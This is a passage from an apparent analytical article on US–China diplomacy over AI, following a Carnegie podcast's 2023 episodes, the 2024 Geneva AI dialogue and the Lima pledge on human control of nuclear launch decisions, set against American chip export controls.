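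Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group made the point most relevant to AI, although she was talking about climate change. She said the United States wanted to compete with China in some fields and cooperate in others, which China had always opposed. Wang had just told Kerry again that climate cooperation could not be separated from the overall relationship. Hsiao wanted to see whether Beijing would adjust its position. If it did not, any talks on AI would run into the chip controls.

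The published portion doesn't mention AI or chips. Carnegie's summary of the August episode lists "trade to technology" among the unaddressed issues and includes the question of whether military talks would reopen, but it doesn't mention AI either.

Haenle's last episode, on 13 November, looked ahead to Biden's meeting with Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. He and Chong discussed US–China relations and how Southeast Asia saw the two powers. Their companion article, *Biden and Xi Meet at APEC* (Haenle and Chong, 2023), says governments in the region would prefer Washington and Beijing to manage their relationship, even if they could not get along. Again, there is no record of anyone mentioning AI. Two days after the episode came out, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI.

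### The AI dialogue

The podcast was off the air when American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The talks supported Hsiao's doubt that cooperation could be separated from competition.

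Biden and Xi made more progress that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, and easy to make because neither government was proposing to hand that decision to a machine, but they did put it in writing. It did not address Maurer's problem of tracking. The podcast, by then back with Chong as host, had released an episode on Taiwan and Southeast Asia two days earlier.

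*Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) describes Biden's approach as a framework for strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence". On AI, the work on competition was much further along than the work on coexistence. By the time Biden left office, his administration had revised the chip controls several times, and the US–China AI dialogue had met once.
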